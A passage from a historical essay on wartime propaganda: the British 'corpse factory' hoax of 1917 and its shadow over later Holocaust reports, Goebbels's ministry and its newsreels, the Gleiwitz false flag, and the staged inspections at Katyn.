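The corpse factory story cost almost nothing to make, because Wile and Mackenzie already read German newspapers for a living and the Belgian text was on sale in London. Distribution, the largest cost in the illustrative campaign described earlier, cost the state very little because newspapers bought and sold the story as news. The Daily Mail alone sold more than a million copies a day.

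The story also spread quickly. The full version appeared in London a week after the Berlin newspaper's report, while the Somme film had taken 51 days to reach a screen. Australian and New Zealand papers printed The Times's first short item on 17 April, a day after London. Reuters sent out the long version the same day, and by 19 April it had appeared in a dozen countries and colonies, from Brazil to Malaya. American papers picked it up in large numbers from 20 April, two weeks after the United States had entered the war.

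Neander thinks the Department of Information approved the worldwide release, though he bases this partly on post-war memoirs. By those accounts, Buchan and Masterman, the head of Wellington House, doubted the story and wanted to leave it alone. Robert Donald, a newspaper editor on the advisory committee, saw its value and pressed for publication. The short items of 16 April then ended the argument, because they did not say whose bodies the Germans were using. The British had just lost about 100,000 men at Arras, by Neander's figure, and their families might have concluded that the bodies were British. The longer version made clear that the dead were German.

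In 1917 MI7 had 13 officers and 25 paid writers, some of whom also worked as newspaper correspondents. According to Clarke, they wrote pamphlets about the corpse factory for translation and distribution in Europe and the Far East.

Army intelligence had a more elaborate plan. An officer under General John Charteris, the head of intelligence at British headquarters in France, offered to forge the diary of a German soldier who had worked in the factory, which the British would plant on a body for a war correspondent to find. Charteris said in 1925 that he had dropped the idea because one mistake in the diary might have exposed the whole story. If so, he weighed the expected cost of exposure, much as in the formula, and decided that a convincing forgery was riskier than a vague report.

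The Germans denied the story by wireless on 20 April and pointed out the meaning of *Kadaver*. The British had cut Germany's transoceanic cables in the first days of the war, so the denial reached most of the world through newspapers that had already printed the accusation. The Times carried the denial on 23 April and called it "definitely and deliberately untrue". The German press said little. Neander suspects that the censors were wary of drawing attention to the story in a country where people already joked that their margarine was corpse fat.

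Nobody measured how many people believed the corpse factory story. Australia's prime minister, Billy Hughes, read an account aloud at election meetings and called it proof that Germany had no right to exist in the civilised world. New Zealand's prime minister, the Chinese ambassador and the Maharajah of Bikaner also expressed horror. But public horror from an ally, or from a country that Britain was trying to bring into the war, is poor evidence of private belief. American papers reported that the Pope was indignant, but nobody ever confirmed it. The Daily Mail hoped that the story would turn Muslims in the Ottoman Empire against their German ally, since the bodies of Turkish soldiers might have been fed to pigs, but it seems to have made no difference there.

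### The government says neither yes nor no

Some politicians wanted the government to publicise the story abroad. Hansard (1917), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that on 25 April one MP had submitted a question asking it to do so in Britain's eastern possessions, and another wanted the story known in Egypt, India and "the East generally". Both withdrew their questions before getting an answer.

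On 30 April Lord Robert Cecil, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that the government knew only what the German press had printed, but that in view of the German army's other actions he found "nothing incredible in the present charge". He thus avoided committing the government to the story without denying it. This was partly ordinary practice, as Badsey notes that the government seldom commented on extreme newspaper claims and that censors judged whether an article threatened security, not whether it was true.

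Soon afterwards the British captured a German army order that seemed to corroborate the story, and the War Office allowed its publication. *The Storm Bursts* (1925), a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper, quotes the order, which required units delivering bodies to the processing plants to state where each came from, the date of death, the illness and any epidemic. This reads like a veterinary rule meant to stop diseased horses from infecting others, but a reader who had already translated *Kadaver* as corpse would have thought it meant human bodies.

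The Foreign Office was apparently less impressed than the War Office. Hansard (1918) records that in July 1918 the foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, told an MP he knew of no new information since Cecil's answer. Either nobody had told him about the order or he did not consider it new information.

### Charteris in New York

The story was discredited more than eight years after it appeared, and only because of an indiscretion on the British side. In October 1925 the New York Times reported that Charteris, by then a Conservative MP on a lecture tour of the United States, had told a private dinner that he invented the corpse factory. By this account, he had two photographs that had been taken from German soldiers, one of dead horses on their way to a processing plant and the other of dead men on their way to burial. He moved the caption with the word *Kadaver* from the horses to the men and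 had the picture sent to a Chinese newspaper in Shanghai, expecting the European press to pick it up.

The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, intervened. Sir Sidney Low, who had worked on Northcliffe's propaganda committee, said that if Charteris was right, Britain owed Germany a full apology. Low had accepted the German denial in 1917, but he complained that the Germans had never let neutrals examine the fat, which might have helped their case. In 1943 the Germans invited outsiders to inspect the mass graves at Katyn.

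Charteris denied everything when he got home. The Evening Post's *Corpse Factories* (1925) quotes him on 3 November calling the allegations absurd, and concludes that the story had gone back to being "not proven". This was a strange verdict, because whether Charteris had invented the factory was a separate question from whether it had ever existed.

In 1925 the British government was reluctant to say that the story was false. According to Hansard (1925), the war secretary, Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, explained at length on 24 November why the War Office had seen no reason to disbelieve it in 1917. When pressed to admit that it was inaccurate, he replied that accuracy was not the question. His department still had nothing to add on 1 December, the day Britain and Germany signed the Locarno treaties in London. Hansard records one MP asking whether "on this day of all days" it would not be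 more generous to say that there was nothing in the story.

On 2 December the foreign secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, finally said that the German chancellor had authorised him to state that the story never had any foundation. He accepted this denial and hoped that nobody would revive "this false report". Neander describes the statement as a formal apology and an admission that Allied propagandists had made the story up, but in the Hansard text Chamberlain neither apologises nor says where the story came from. Neander also writes that the German chancellor and foreign minister were present, but the Greymouth Evening Star's *No “Corpse” Factory* (1925) reports that they left the gallery when the question came up.

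In his 1928 book *Falsehood in War-Time*, the Labour MP Arthur Ponsonby established the lasting account of the affair. He accused the government and its friends in the press of having "encouraged and connived" in spreading the lie. In the 1930s the Nazis used the affair as evidence of British treachery.

### Who began it

Historians still disagree about who started the story. One candidate besides Charteris is Major Hugh Pollard of MI7, who also wrote for the Daily Express. His cousin Ivor Montagu recalled in 1970 that Pollard had claimed to have devised it for Asian countries where people revered their ancestors. Tears ran down Pollard's cheeks as he told the family another of his department's stories, about a consignment of German soap that reached Holland and was buried with full military honours. Montagu was recalling a family boast half a century later, and Pollard plainly enjoyed telling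 tales.

Clarke has found a photograph in the National Archives that seems to match part of the New York story. It shows dead German soldiers tied in bundles on a train, and according to the covering letter, Charteris had forwarded it for propaganda. This is good evidence that his office helped to spread the story. But the letter is dated 17 September 1917, five months after the London papers printed the story, so the photograph does not prove that he started it. Neander reaches much the same view of Charteris by another route.

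The best-supported account of the story's origin is messier than either boast. Rumours about German corpse fat had circulated in France and Britain since 1915. In March 1917 the North China Herald, an English-language paper in Shanghai, printed a version in which a German admiral bragged about extracting glycerine from dead soldiers. The Belgian exile press added the factory, and Wile and Mackenzie added what passed for a German confession. The historian Adrian Gregory argues that most atrocity stories reached the press from rumour in this way, and that the public misled newspapers at least as often as newspapers misled the public. Neander instead describes a feedback loop, in which editors choose which rumours to print and publication makes those rumours respectable. That seems right in this case, because soldiers' gossip had circulated for two years before a mistranslation in The Times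 made it world news.

### Reports from Poland

On 2 September 1942 the Polish embassy in Washington received a cable from Switzerland. In it Recha Sternbuch, who represented a Jewish rescue organisation, reported that the Germans had murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto and were making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. The Germans had in fact murdered more Jews than she reported, but the soap claim was a rumour that closely resembled the 1917 story.

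Later that month the American consul in Geneva, Paul Squire, remarked that such reports included stories "obviously left over from the horror tales of the last war". On 27 August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that the reports from Poland reminded him of tales from the last war about making fat from human corpses, which he called "a grotesque lie". In September 1944, after the Red Army had overrun the Majdanek camp, The Christian Century, an American Protestant magazine, called the parallel with the corpse factory "too striking to be overlooked". The historian Walter Laqueur concluded that nobody wanted to be fooled twice in one generation.

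These people cited the hoax themselves at the time, but it may not have been their real reason for doubting. Cavendish-Bentinck had access to decrypted German police and SS messages that mentioned the killing of Jews. He was also writing eight months after the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, had read a declaration to the House of Commons confirming that Germany was exterminating them. The Jewish Virtual Library's *British Doubt Reports of Mass Murder of Polish Jews* adds that he thought Poles and Jews were exaggerating to stiffen British resolve.

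His colleague Roger Allen of the Foreign Office doubted the gas chambers for other reasons. He could not see what advantage they had over a machine gun or starvation, and he distrusted the reports because they were general and tended to come from Jewish sources. The first objection came from a failure to imagine killing on an industrial scale and the second from prejudice, so the corpse factory story explains neither.

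### What ministries chose not to say

In July 1941 a Ministry of Information planning document advised that atrocity news should be used very sparingly and only about "indisputably innocent people", and that it should not refer to Jews. Writers who blame the corpse factory story for later disbelief can cite the first part of this advice, since a ministry that feared another debunking would have had good reason to limit atrocity news.

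The rule about Jews needs a different explanation, because reports of murdered Jews were no harder to believe than reports of murdered Poles. The historian Michael Fleming, writing in The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, says that officials feared such news would feed antisemitism in Britain. The Foreign Office also worried that the public might demand rescue, refuge or retaliation, all of which could take resources from the war, and that attention to Jewish suffering might complicate British rule in Palestine.

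Fleming thinks officials and editors had enough information but passed over it because it did not suit the way Britain wanted to describe the war. The record of what reached London fits this account better than simple disbelief. In May 1942 a report from the Bund, a Jewish socialist party in Poland, said the Germans had killed 700,000 Jews. The ministry relaxed its policy, the Daily Telegraph printed the figures on 25 June, and the minister of information repeated the news to journalists on 9 July. Coverage then faded until the end of the year. Between November 1942 and June 1944, 45 reports about German actions against Jews at Auschwitz reached the West, most of them from the Polish underground, whose military intelligence the Allies prized. British national newspapers did not report the systematic murder there.

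Mosley describes historians' disagreement over how much the press printed. Andrew Sharf, who worked from a collection of cuttings, found plenty of coverage, while Laqueur, Tony Kushner and Joanne Reilly found less but had not surveyed the papers systematically. Laqueur gives another reason why the news made so little impression: readers could feel for one family but not for millions, and the numbers meant almost nothing to them. Late in 1943 the MP Harold Nicolson wrote that the press was bored with atrocity stories, which is different from thinking them false.

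### Did people believe the photographs?

Home Intelligence, the part of the Ministry of Information that monitored public opinion, asked about atrocity photographs twice in 1942, with different results.

The Ministry of Information's *Atrocity Photographs in the Press*, dated 25 February, collects accounts from eleven regional offices of reactions to newspaper pictures of Germans hanging Russians. Most people were indifferent. The summary called the suspicion that the pictures were fakes "widespread", but only four of the eleven accounts mention it. People in eastern England suspected fakes and newspaper "stunts", and the north-western office suggested printing such pictures with a government guarantee of authenticity. In London nobody seemed to question the pictures, and in the Rhondda, a Welsh mining valley, they caused something close to fury.

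The Ministry of Information's *Reactions to atrocity photographs at aerodrome sites*, dated 25 June, is the better evidence because it has numbers. The Air Ministry had shown building workers six captioned photographs of German atrocities in Russia, including starved prisoners and a mutilated corpse. Of the 159 workers interviewed, 65% thought the pictures were genuine, with little difference between the British and the Irish. Overall, 104 thought showing the pictures was a good idea, but British and Irish workers differed sharply on this. Among the British, 92 approved and 19 did not, compared with 12 and 15 among the Irish.

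About two workers in three believed the photographs, seventeen years after Charteris's dinner. The rest doubted them or were not sure, which is a lot of doubt about photographs of real crimes. But neither report mentions the corpse factory, and nobody seems to have asked the doubters why. General distrust of wartime newspapers would produce the same figures. The photographs also did not concern the murder of Jews, which would have been a harder test.

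Neander says there can be no doubt that the soap stories undermined the news from Poland and delayed action that might have saved many lives. There is good evidence that they undermined the news among some officials and editors. Showing that they delayed action would require a decision that the old hoax changed, and the known documents do not contain one. The Foreign Office had reasons to avoid rescue even when it believed the reports, and it would still have had those reasons if The Times had translated *Kadaver* correctly.

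The story also complicates the formula, which counts lost credibility against the state that told the lie. By 1942 the British state was losing very little from a lie told in 1917. Any remaining harm fell on Jews and Poles, whose true reports sounded like the old false one. They had no part in telling it, and Charteris had no reason to consider them when he weighed the risks of a forged diary.

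## The German propaganda ministry and its newsreel, 1933–1945

As Tegel (2004) explains in *Third Reich newsreels*, the Nazis and others on the German right blamed the defeat of 1918 partly on Britain's skill at propaganda, which spared them from admitting that Germany had lost on the battlefield. The propaganda ministry that the Nazis founded in 1933 worked openly, unlike Britain's Wellington House, which had worked in secret through private authors. The ministry employed about 2,000 people by 1939 and controlled most of what Germans could legally read, hear or watch.

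### Building the ministry

Hitler and President Hindenburg signed the decree creating the Reich Ministry of Public Enlightenment and Propaganda on 13 March 1933. The short decree, reproduced in German History Intersections' *Erlaß über die Errichtung des Reichsministeriums für Volksaufklärung und Propaganda* (1933), allowed the chancellor to give the new minister work that belonged to other ministries, even when this cut into their basic responsibilities. The minister, Joseph Goebbels, had run the Nazi Party's propaganda since 1929. The Archivportal-D page *Reichsministerium für Volksaufklärung und Propaganda* says that he had certainly planned such a ministry before the party took power. Hitler presented the idea to his cabinet two days before the decree and made it sound harmless.

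The ministry's budget rose from 14 million marks in 1933 to 187 million in 1941, or from about €65 million to about €800 million in 2021 money. The 1941 budget was roughly two marks for each person in Germany.

The budget leaves out much of the propaganda effort, because the armed forces had their own propaganda units and the party had its own propagandists. The party's report on its war work, in Calvin University's German Propaganda Archive, says that at least half of these propagandists had joined the forces. It also describes speakers and meetings as the party's main method, so film and radio were only part of the effort. Goebbels did not control all of it either. Kallis (2005) contrasts his drive to centralise propaganda with the rival networks inside the regime, such as that of Otto Dietrich, Hitler's press chief.

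The ministry controlled the press largely by instructing editors. A 1940 photograph shows Goebbels addressing the country's editors-in-chief in the ministry's conference room. *Joseph Goebbels Speaks to the Editors-in-Chief of the German Press* (German History in Documents and Images) reports that newspapers glorified victories and often ignored defeats. The Reich Chamber of Culture, founded in September 1933, decided who could work in the arts and required its members to prove "Aryan" descent.

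The state took over the film industry more quietly. In 1937 a government front company bought 72.6% of Ufa, the country's largest film company. Three early feature films glorifying the Nazi movement had lost money, and Goebbels had learned from them that people would not pay to see obvious propaganda. His ministry commissioned only about 96 of the 1,097 features Germany produced between 1933 and 1945. He put most of his film propaganda into the newsreel, which audiences had to sit through before the comedy or thriller they had come to see.

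To reach people at home, the government had radio manufacturers build a cheap standard set, the People's Receiver. It went on sale in August 1933 for 76 marks, and a smaller model followed in 1938 for 35. The number of licensed sets rose from about 4 million when Hitler took office to about 16 million in the early 1940s. Listeners paid two marks a month for a licence and the ministry received a share of the money, so the audience paid for much of the propaganda. Once the war began, the government made listening to foreign stations a crime.

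### One week's newsreel

From late 1938 every German cinema had to show a newsreel. Several companies still made them, and Tegel says this had the advantage of hiding how far the state controlled them. After the war began, Goebbels merged the companies, and from June 1940 there was a single newsreel, *Die Deutsche Wochenschau* ("The German Weekly Review"). It ran until March 1945.

Issue 599 of the newsreel, dated 25 February 1942, ran for 29 minutes and 18 seconds. *Die Deutsche Wochenschau im Blitzkrieg und Untergang des III. Reiches*, a German study that compares newsreels with Leni Riefenstahl's film of the 1936 Olympics, describes the issue in detail.

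Most of the newsreel's pictures came from the propaganda companies, units of cameramen, photographers and reporters that the armed forces set up in 1938. They sent their footage to Berlin for the sole use of the propaganda ministry. Editors there cut it and added commentary, music and nearly all the sounds of battle. Goebbels was closely involved in the editing, and Hitler often watched the result before its release and asked for changes.

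Issue 599 opens with Hitler speaking to young soldiers in Berlin, in a scene with 17 shots in 39 seconds. Viewers did not hear Hitler, because a narrator summarised the speech over solemn music. The film then shows officer cadets training, a quiet stretch of the front in Finland, and the fighting in Russia, where engineers repair a bridge, a police regiment attacks on skis and the camera passes over dead and captured Soviet soldiers. A war reporter appears briefly at work, which must have encouraged viewers to trust the pictures. The next scenes are in Africa, where General Rommel's tanks advance and a crowd cheers his troops in Benghazi.

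The submarine sequence shows how editing could deceive with real footage. It appears to show a single voyage. A boat leaves for the American coast under a captain named Topp, reaches the New York skyline, sinks a freighter and survives a depth-charge attack in which the lights fail and water comes in. According to the study, the editors arranged times and places for emotional effect, and a viewer could not know whether the boat in port, the boat off New York and the boat under attack were the same one.

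The newsreel also deceived people by leaving things out. Soviet troops had surrounded about 100,000 German soldiers at Demyansk, south of Leningrad, more than two weeks before the issue came out. The study's account of the Russian sequence includes repairs, supplies, a medal ceremony and successful attacks, but no encirclement. Even if every shot of the Russian front was genuine, the audience would still have got a false idea of the war there. Stamm similarly calls the picture potentially a very authentic element of the newsreel, but refuses to call the newsreels themselves authentic.

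The last sequence shows German warships breaking through the English Channel, which they did on 12 February, so the delay was 13 days. German troops had retaken Benghazi about four weeks before the issue came out. The process was much faster when the event was in Berlin and the regime was in a hurry. Hitler came home from the French campaign on 6 July 1940, and the censor approved the film of his return on 10 July, according to the catalogue entry for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Die Deutsche Wochenschau*. In 1899 Vitagraph had shown its film of Admiral Dewey's parade within five hours, but it had to supply only one theatre with one film, while the ministry had to supply cinemas across a continent.

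In wartime about 2,000 prints of the newsreel went out each week. That was too few for Germany's 7,000 or so cinemas, so many audiences must have seen an issue late or shared a print with a neighbouring town. Germans bought about a billion cinema tickets in 1942, or some 20 million a week. These figures count visits rather than people, since many people went more than once a week, but few modern campaigns can be as sure that anyone watched to the end.

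### The attack on the Gleiwitz radio station

The regime faked events for its war propaganda as well as choosing and arranging real pictures. In August 1939 Hitler wanted an excuse to invade Poland. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police and the SS security service, told an SS officer, Alfred Naujocks, to fake a Polish attack on the radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the border. In *Statement Alfred Naujocks*, his later sworn account to the Allies, Naujocks quotes Heydrich as wanting evidence "for the foreign press and the German propaganda".

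Naujocks took five or six men to Gleiwitz and waited. Heydrich telephoned the code word at noon on 31 August, and at eight that evening the men seized the station, broadcast a short anti-German message and left a man's body behind as proof. The Gestapo, the secret police, had supplied the man from a group of prisoners it called "Canned Goods". Historians have identified him as Franciszek Honiok, a local farmer known for his Polish sympathies.

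Gleiwitz was one of several staged incidents that night. At the customs house in Hochlinden, according to History Hit's *How a False Flag Sparked World War Two*, the SS dressed six concentration camp prisoners in Polish uniforms and shot them. The Nuremberg trial transcript on PHDN, a French history site, includes Naujocks's account of a plan to bring reporters to the scene of one such incident and then have the police write a report. The next morning, after the invasion had begun, Hitler told the Reichstag there had been fourteen border incidents overnight, three of them very serious.

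The raid was cheap, since it took only a handful of men and one murder, and a head of government was using it within a day. But it doesn't seem to have convinced many people abroad. On 29 August, two days before the raid, the British reporter Clare Hollingworth had already told readers of the Daily Telegraph that ten German mobile divisions were waiting on the Polish border. Britain and France declared war on 3 September, but their promises to Poland would probably have led them to do so anyway, so this is weak evidence of what they believed about Gleiwitz. The regime's own behaviour is better evidence, because it would not have needed more proof of Polish guilt if the raid had been convincing. German History in Documents and Images' *Alleged War Guilt* describes how, that autumn, the former German ambassador to Poland was still showing foreign journalists captured documents from Warsaw to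 prove that Poland was to blame.

Hitler may not have cared much whether foreigners believed him. He had told his generals on 22 August that he would provide a propaganda reason for the war, plausible or not, because nobody would later ask the victor whether he had told the truth. In the formula's terms, he expected the loss from exposure to be close to zero because he expected to win. The raid was fully exposed only after he had lost, when the Nuremberg court heard Naujocks's account in December 1945. Much of what historians know about it still depends on this one participant.

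Germans were more likely to believe the excuse because their newspapers had spent weeks accusing Poland of atrocities against its German minority. A raid on a German radio station fitted what readers already thought.

### Reports from the cinemas

From May 1940 the security service sent agents to cinemas to watch how people reacted to the newsreel, and used their observations in secret reports on public opinion for the country's leaders. The agents could hear laughter and applause but not opinions that people kept to themselves.

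In 1940 audiences were keen to see the newsreel, which had real victories to show. One issue about France, listed in Imperial War Museums' *Die Deutsche Wochenschau*, celebrates Germany's victory there in 39 days. French newspapers had predicted that a fuel shortage would stop the German tanks, and the newsreel's makers replied with shots of men loading petrol drums. Goebbels said he preferred true stories that embarrassed the enemy, and this was close to that.

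The defeat at Stalingrad badly damaged the newsreel's reputation. Hitler had said in November 1942 that Germany had all but taken the city. In February 1943 the regime announced that the Sixth Army had fought to its last breath, though about 90,000 of its men had surrendered. The security service reported that year that people were waiting outside cinemas until the newsreel ended. Goebbels responded by having the doors closed when it started, so anyone who skipped the newsreel also missed the main film.

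The reports do not measure disbelief. Someone standing in the street may have thought the newsreel was false, but he may also have been tired of the war, or afraid of seeing the place where his son was fighting. Officials sometimes rewrote the reports as well. Tegel gives the example of *Jud Süss*, an antisemitic feature film shown in Luxembourg. The local agent recorded some comments against Jews from the audience, which became "demonstrations" after the report passed through Berlin. That error flattered the regime. Reports that the newsreel was losing its audience are probably more trustworthy, since the men who wrote them had little to gain from bad news.

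If people avoid a newsreel, fewer see it and a smaller share of its viewers believe it. Locking the cinema doors restored its reach but could not make viewers believe it.

### Measuring the effect of radio

The best measurement of the effects of Nazi propaganda concerns radio before the war. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares parts of Germany that had better and worse access to radio. It uses local differences in signal strength, which depended largely on where the transmitters stood and what hills lay in the way. Simply comparing listeners with everyone else would be misleading, because people who buy radios differ from people who don't.

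Before 1933 the democratic government used radio to broadcast news favourable to itself, which slowed the growth of Nazi support in areas with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations switched to supporting him, and by the election five weeks later, on 5 March, the effect had reversed. Radio then helped the party recruit members, and later led ordinary people to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities.

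Antisemitic broadcasts had the most effect in places where antisemitism had historically been strong. They had a negative effect where it had been weak, and seem to have put people off there.

This is stronger evidence than a full cinema or an agent's report, because it compares places that received more and less of the same propaganda. However, the study measures the behaviour of areas rather than individual listeners, and a strong signal does not show that anybody was listening. The March election also took place amid arrests and street violence, though these would distort the comparison only if they were worse in places with good reception. The study does not measure the effect of the propaganda ministry as a whole, since areas with poor reception still had newspapers and rallies. It also concerns peacetime persuasion, while the ministry later had to use the newsreel to explain a war that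 Germany was starting to lose.

### Telling people what they already thought

The historian Ian Kershaw had argued decades earlier that propaganda reinforces existing opinions much more easily than it makes people accept something new. Tegel contrasts his argument with an older belief that Nazi propaganda was extremely effective because of its organisation and techniques. Welch's *Nazi Propaganda and the Volksgemeinschaft* examines how far the regime's claim to have created a "people's community" without class divisions matched reality. The findings on radio support Kershaw, at least on antisemitism, and also show that propaganda can backfire when people dislike its message.

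The German newsreels shown abroad are a rougher test of the same idea. The ministry eventually made a foreign version in 36 languages and varied its contents by country. But in Luxembourg the Germans showed the German newsreel, because they regarded the local language as a dialect of German. Audiences there had no trouble understanding it, and they hated it. One agent reported that anybody who thought Luxembourg could be won over was "living on the moon or suffering severe dementia". The same audiences enjoyed German feature films, including one hostile to Czechs, apparently without noticing the message.

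Audiences in France disrupted newsreels by whistling, coughing, clapping at the wrong moments and, at least once, using sneezing powder. Some cinemas kept the lights partly on during newsreels so that the authorities could see who was misbehaving. According to *German newsreel propaganda in France* (Bowles, 2004), the French-language newsreel of 1940 to 1942 delighted a minority who already supported collaboration.

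The Germans had more success at hiding the source in Prague, where they let Karel Peceny keep his Czech newsreel company, Aktualita. He resisted several attempts to take it from him, partly because he wanted to keep his valuable film archive. But he gave way on content, and by 1943 his newsreel was supporting German policy. The war years were very profitable for Peceny, who covered Goebbels's visit to Prague lavishly and sent in a large bill. The Germans got a newsreel with a Czech name without building a company, although it may not have fooled viewers. Audiences had jeered at newsreels in 1939 and 1940, and a fit of coughing at the sight of the German governor led to an official complaint.

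### What better technology would have changed

No published account divides the ministry's 187 million marks into production, distribution and other spending, so the balance of costs is a judgement, though it seems fairly clear. The permanent staff, studios and camera units were fixed costs, which the state paid whether an issue was good or bad. Distribution required film stock, transport, transmitters and millions of radio sets, but the audience paid for much of this through tickets, licences and the price of a radio. Once these were in place, editing another half-hour of newsreel cost comparatively little. In the formula, fixed costs (F) and distribution costs (D) were large, and the cost of each additional item (m) was small.

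Generative AI would have replaced some of the cameramen and some of the editing, but not the printing of 1,600 kilometres of film or the orders that made cinemas show it. Digital distribution would have saved more. But the ministry's main advantage was that Germans had few legal alternatives, which depended on police and laws rather than anything software could provide. The costs of those police and laws do not appear in the propaganda budget.

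Faster production would not have helped the newsreel much inside Germany. Radio already announced victories within hours, and people went to the cinema to see pictures of what they had heard. After Stalingrad, soldiers home on leave and letters from the front would have contradicted even a prompt false report of victory. Invented battle scenes might have done harm, since the newsreel's greatest strength was that men at the front had shot much of its footage.

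In Norway, faster propaganda might have persuaded some people. Vidkun Quisling's Norwegian fascist party did not have a newsreel until August 1941, more than a year after the German invasion. Tegel thinks the newsreel had a chance of persuading Norwegians to back the likely winner only in its first few months. With today's tools, a small party could have started in April 1940, when Germany looked unbeatable, and had more than a year longer to make its case. Most Norwegians would probably still have refused to listen to Quisling, but some who were waiting to see who would win might have made up their minds sooner.

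## What outside inspectors were shown at Katyn and Theresienstadt

On 13 April 1943 Germany announced that its troops had found mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk in western Russia, and accused the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, of killing them. The accusation was true, but by then foreigners believed very little of what Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry told them, so he needed outsiders to confirm it. Germany brought in foreign doctors, journalists and prisoners of war to see the bodies.

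In January 1944, after the Red Army had retaken the Katyn area, the Soviet government invited its own visitors and told them the Germans had committed the massacre. Five months later, the SS showed a Red Cross delegate around Theresienstadt, a ghetto north of Prague that it had beautified for the visit. Only the inspection the Germans had arranged at Katyn correctly found the Soviets responsible, and the Allied governments disregarded it.

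### Dating the Katyn graves

After the Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland in September 1939, the NKVD picked out about 15,400 officers, officials, doctors, lawyers and priests and held them in three special camps. It emptied the camps in April and May 1940. About 400 of the prisoners reappeared in another camp, and nobody heard from the rest. The Germans captured Smolensk in July 1941, so the Soviets were guilty if the men had died in the spring of 1940, and the Germans were guilty if they had died in late 1941.

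The Germans invited twelve forensic experts from twelve European countries to Katyn. Nearly all came from states that Germany occupied or counted as allies, and François Naville of Geneva was the only real neutral. On 30 April they signed a statement that the Poles had died in the spring of 1940. A U.S. congressional committee questioned five of them nine years later, and all five stood by the statement, according to the committee's first report, *The Katyn Forest Massacre* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1952). By then, two others who lived under communist rule had cast doubt on it in radio talks.

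The medical evidence was the least secure. Most of the victims had died from a single shot in the back of the head, which suggested practised killers but did not show when the shootings took place. The Hungarian expert, Ferenc Orsós, dated the deaths partly from growths he had found inside the skulls. An Italian colleague told the committee that he had agreed on the strength of Orsós's research, so the medical dating rested largely on one man's work. Soviet doctors later opened bodies from the same forest and reached the opposite conclusion.

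The letters, diaries and newspapers in the dead men's pockets were better evidence, and they pointed to the spring of 1940. The Soviets later said that the Germans had removed everything with a later date, but the prisoners' letters home had stopped too. A Polish bureau in Russia received thousands of inquiries about the missing men, and not one family reported any news of them after May 1940. The Germans could have removed papers from the bodies, but they could hardly have got thousands of Polish families, most of whom hated them, to hide a year of letters.

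Ferdinand Goetel, who went to Katyn with the Polish Red Cross, recalled that the German lieutenant in charge of visitors asked the Poles why the name Kozelsk kept appearing on the postcards. Many of them carried the address of Kozelsk, the camp from which these prisoners had come. When Goetel explained this, the lieutenant made a note and went to tell his colleagues. His question is also evidence against forgery, because anyone who had planted the postcards would have known the answer.

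The victims' clothes persuaded even the most reluctant witnesses. In May 1943 the Germans took two American officers captured in North Africa, John Van Vliet and Donald Stewart, to see the graves. "I hated the Germans, I didn't want to believe them," Van Vliet wrote. Both men noticed, without prompting, that the dead wore winter clothing and boots with hardly any wear. As prisoners themselves, they knew that a year in a camp would have worn the boots out if the Poles had lived until the Germans arrived.

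At Katyn, the visiting doctors could test the German account by choosing which bodies to open. Naville and his Danish colleague also took home papers, buttons and a cigarette holder, which they gave to the committee in 1952. German publicity still overstated the death toll, claiming 11,000 dead when the Polish Red Cross counted 4,143 exhumed bodies and another 110 left in the ground.

The American committee was not neutral either. It sat during the Korean War, compared Katyn with communist atrocities in Korea, and accepted a masked witness's claim to have seen Russian soldiers shoot 200 Poles in early November, months away from the known killings. But records that Moscow released in the 1990s confirm its main finding.

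### Why the Allies set the finding aside

The Polish government in exile in London had been asking Moscow about its missing officers since 1941. Its defence minister said that Poles had "become accustomed to the lies of German propaganda" but that the German account was too detailed to ignore. The government asked the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), based in neutral Switzerland, to investigate. The ICRC would act only if Poland, Germany and the Soviet Union all agreed. The Soviets accused the Poles of collaborating with the Nazis and broke off relations on 26 April.

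Fischer explains in *Stalin's Killing Field*, an article in a CIA history journal, that Goebbels hoped the massacre would divide the Soviet Union from Britain and the United States. He separated only the Poles from the Soviets, which the US National Archives counts as a partial success. Winston Churchill's protest to Stalin was mild. In a draft that Welles, the American under-secretary of state, passed to President Roosevelt, Churchill expressed disappointment that Stalin had acted before hearing the result of Churchill's approach to the Poles.

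American officials could dismiss the Katyn story because Goebbels was telling it. According to the Cold War Radio Museum, Elmer Davis, the head of the US Office of War Information, told radio listeners in May 1943 that it was "fishy". He had not checked with the State Department, where a memorandum of 22 April had advised against taking any definite position. His staff and a Federal Communications Commission official also pressed a Detroit radio station to limit its Polish commentator to news-agency reports on Katyn. In July 1952, TIME (1952) noted that many non-communists still regarded the charge against the Soviets as Nazi propaganda.

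American officials also suppressed the finding when it came from their own side, so distrust of Goebbels cannot be the whole explanation. Van Vliet dictated a report at the Pentagon in May 1945, as soon as he was free. General Clayton Bissell, the head of army intelligence, had a single copy made, marked it top secret and ordered Van Vliet to keep quiet. The report then disappeared. Bissell told the committee, whose final report to the U.S. House of Representatives came out in December 1952, that he had seen "great possibilities of embarrassment" in it. In 1944, Roosevelt's friend George Earle, a special envoy in the Balkans, had brought the president secret documents and photographs, but Roosevelt called the case against the Soviets "entirely German propaganda".

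Sumner Welles and Averell Harriman, the wartime ambassador to Moscow, told the committee that military necessity had come first and that the Allies had feared a separate peace between Stalin and Hitler. A more trusted publisher would therefore probably not have changed Allied policy in 1943, but it might have changed public opinion and so made the policy harder to defend. As with the true reports of the Holocaust that reminded officials of the corpse factory story, the victims' own people suffered because of earlier lies.

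### A press trip to Smolensk

The Red Army retook Smolensk on 25 September 1943. According to Fischer, the NKVD then destroyed a cemetery that the Polish Red Cross had built at Katyn and removed other evidence. A commission of Soviet citizens under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko began examining bodies on 16 January 1944. Within a week, Soviet officials sent foreign correspondents to Smolensk to see its work, along with John Melby, a diplomat at the American embassy, and Kathleen Harriman, the ambassador's 25-year-old daughter. TIME (1944) reported that the hosts had planned to send everyone by car with their own food, but provided a well-stocked special train when Harriman asked to come.

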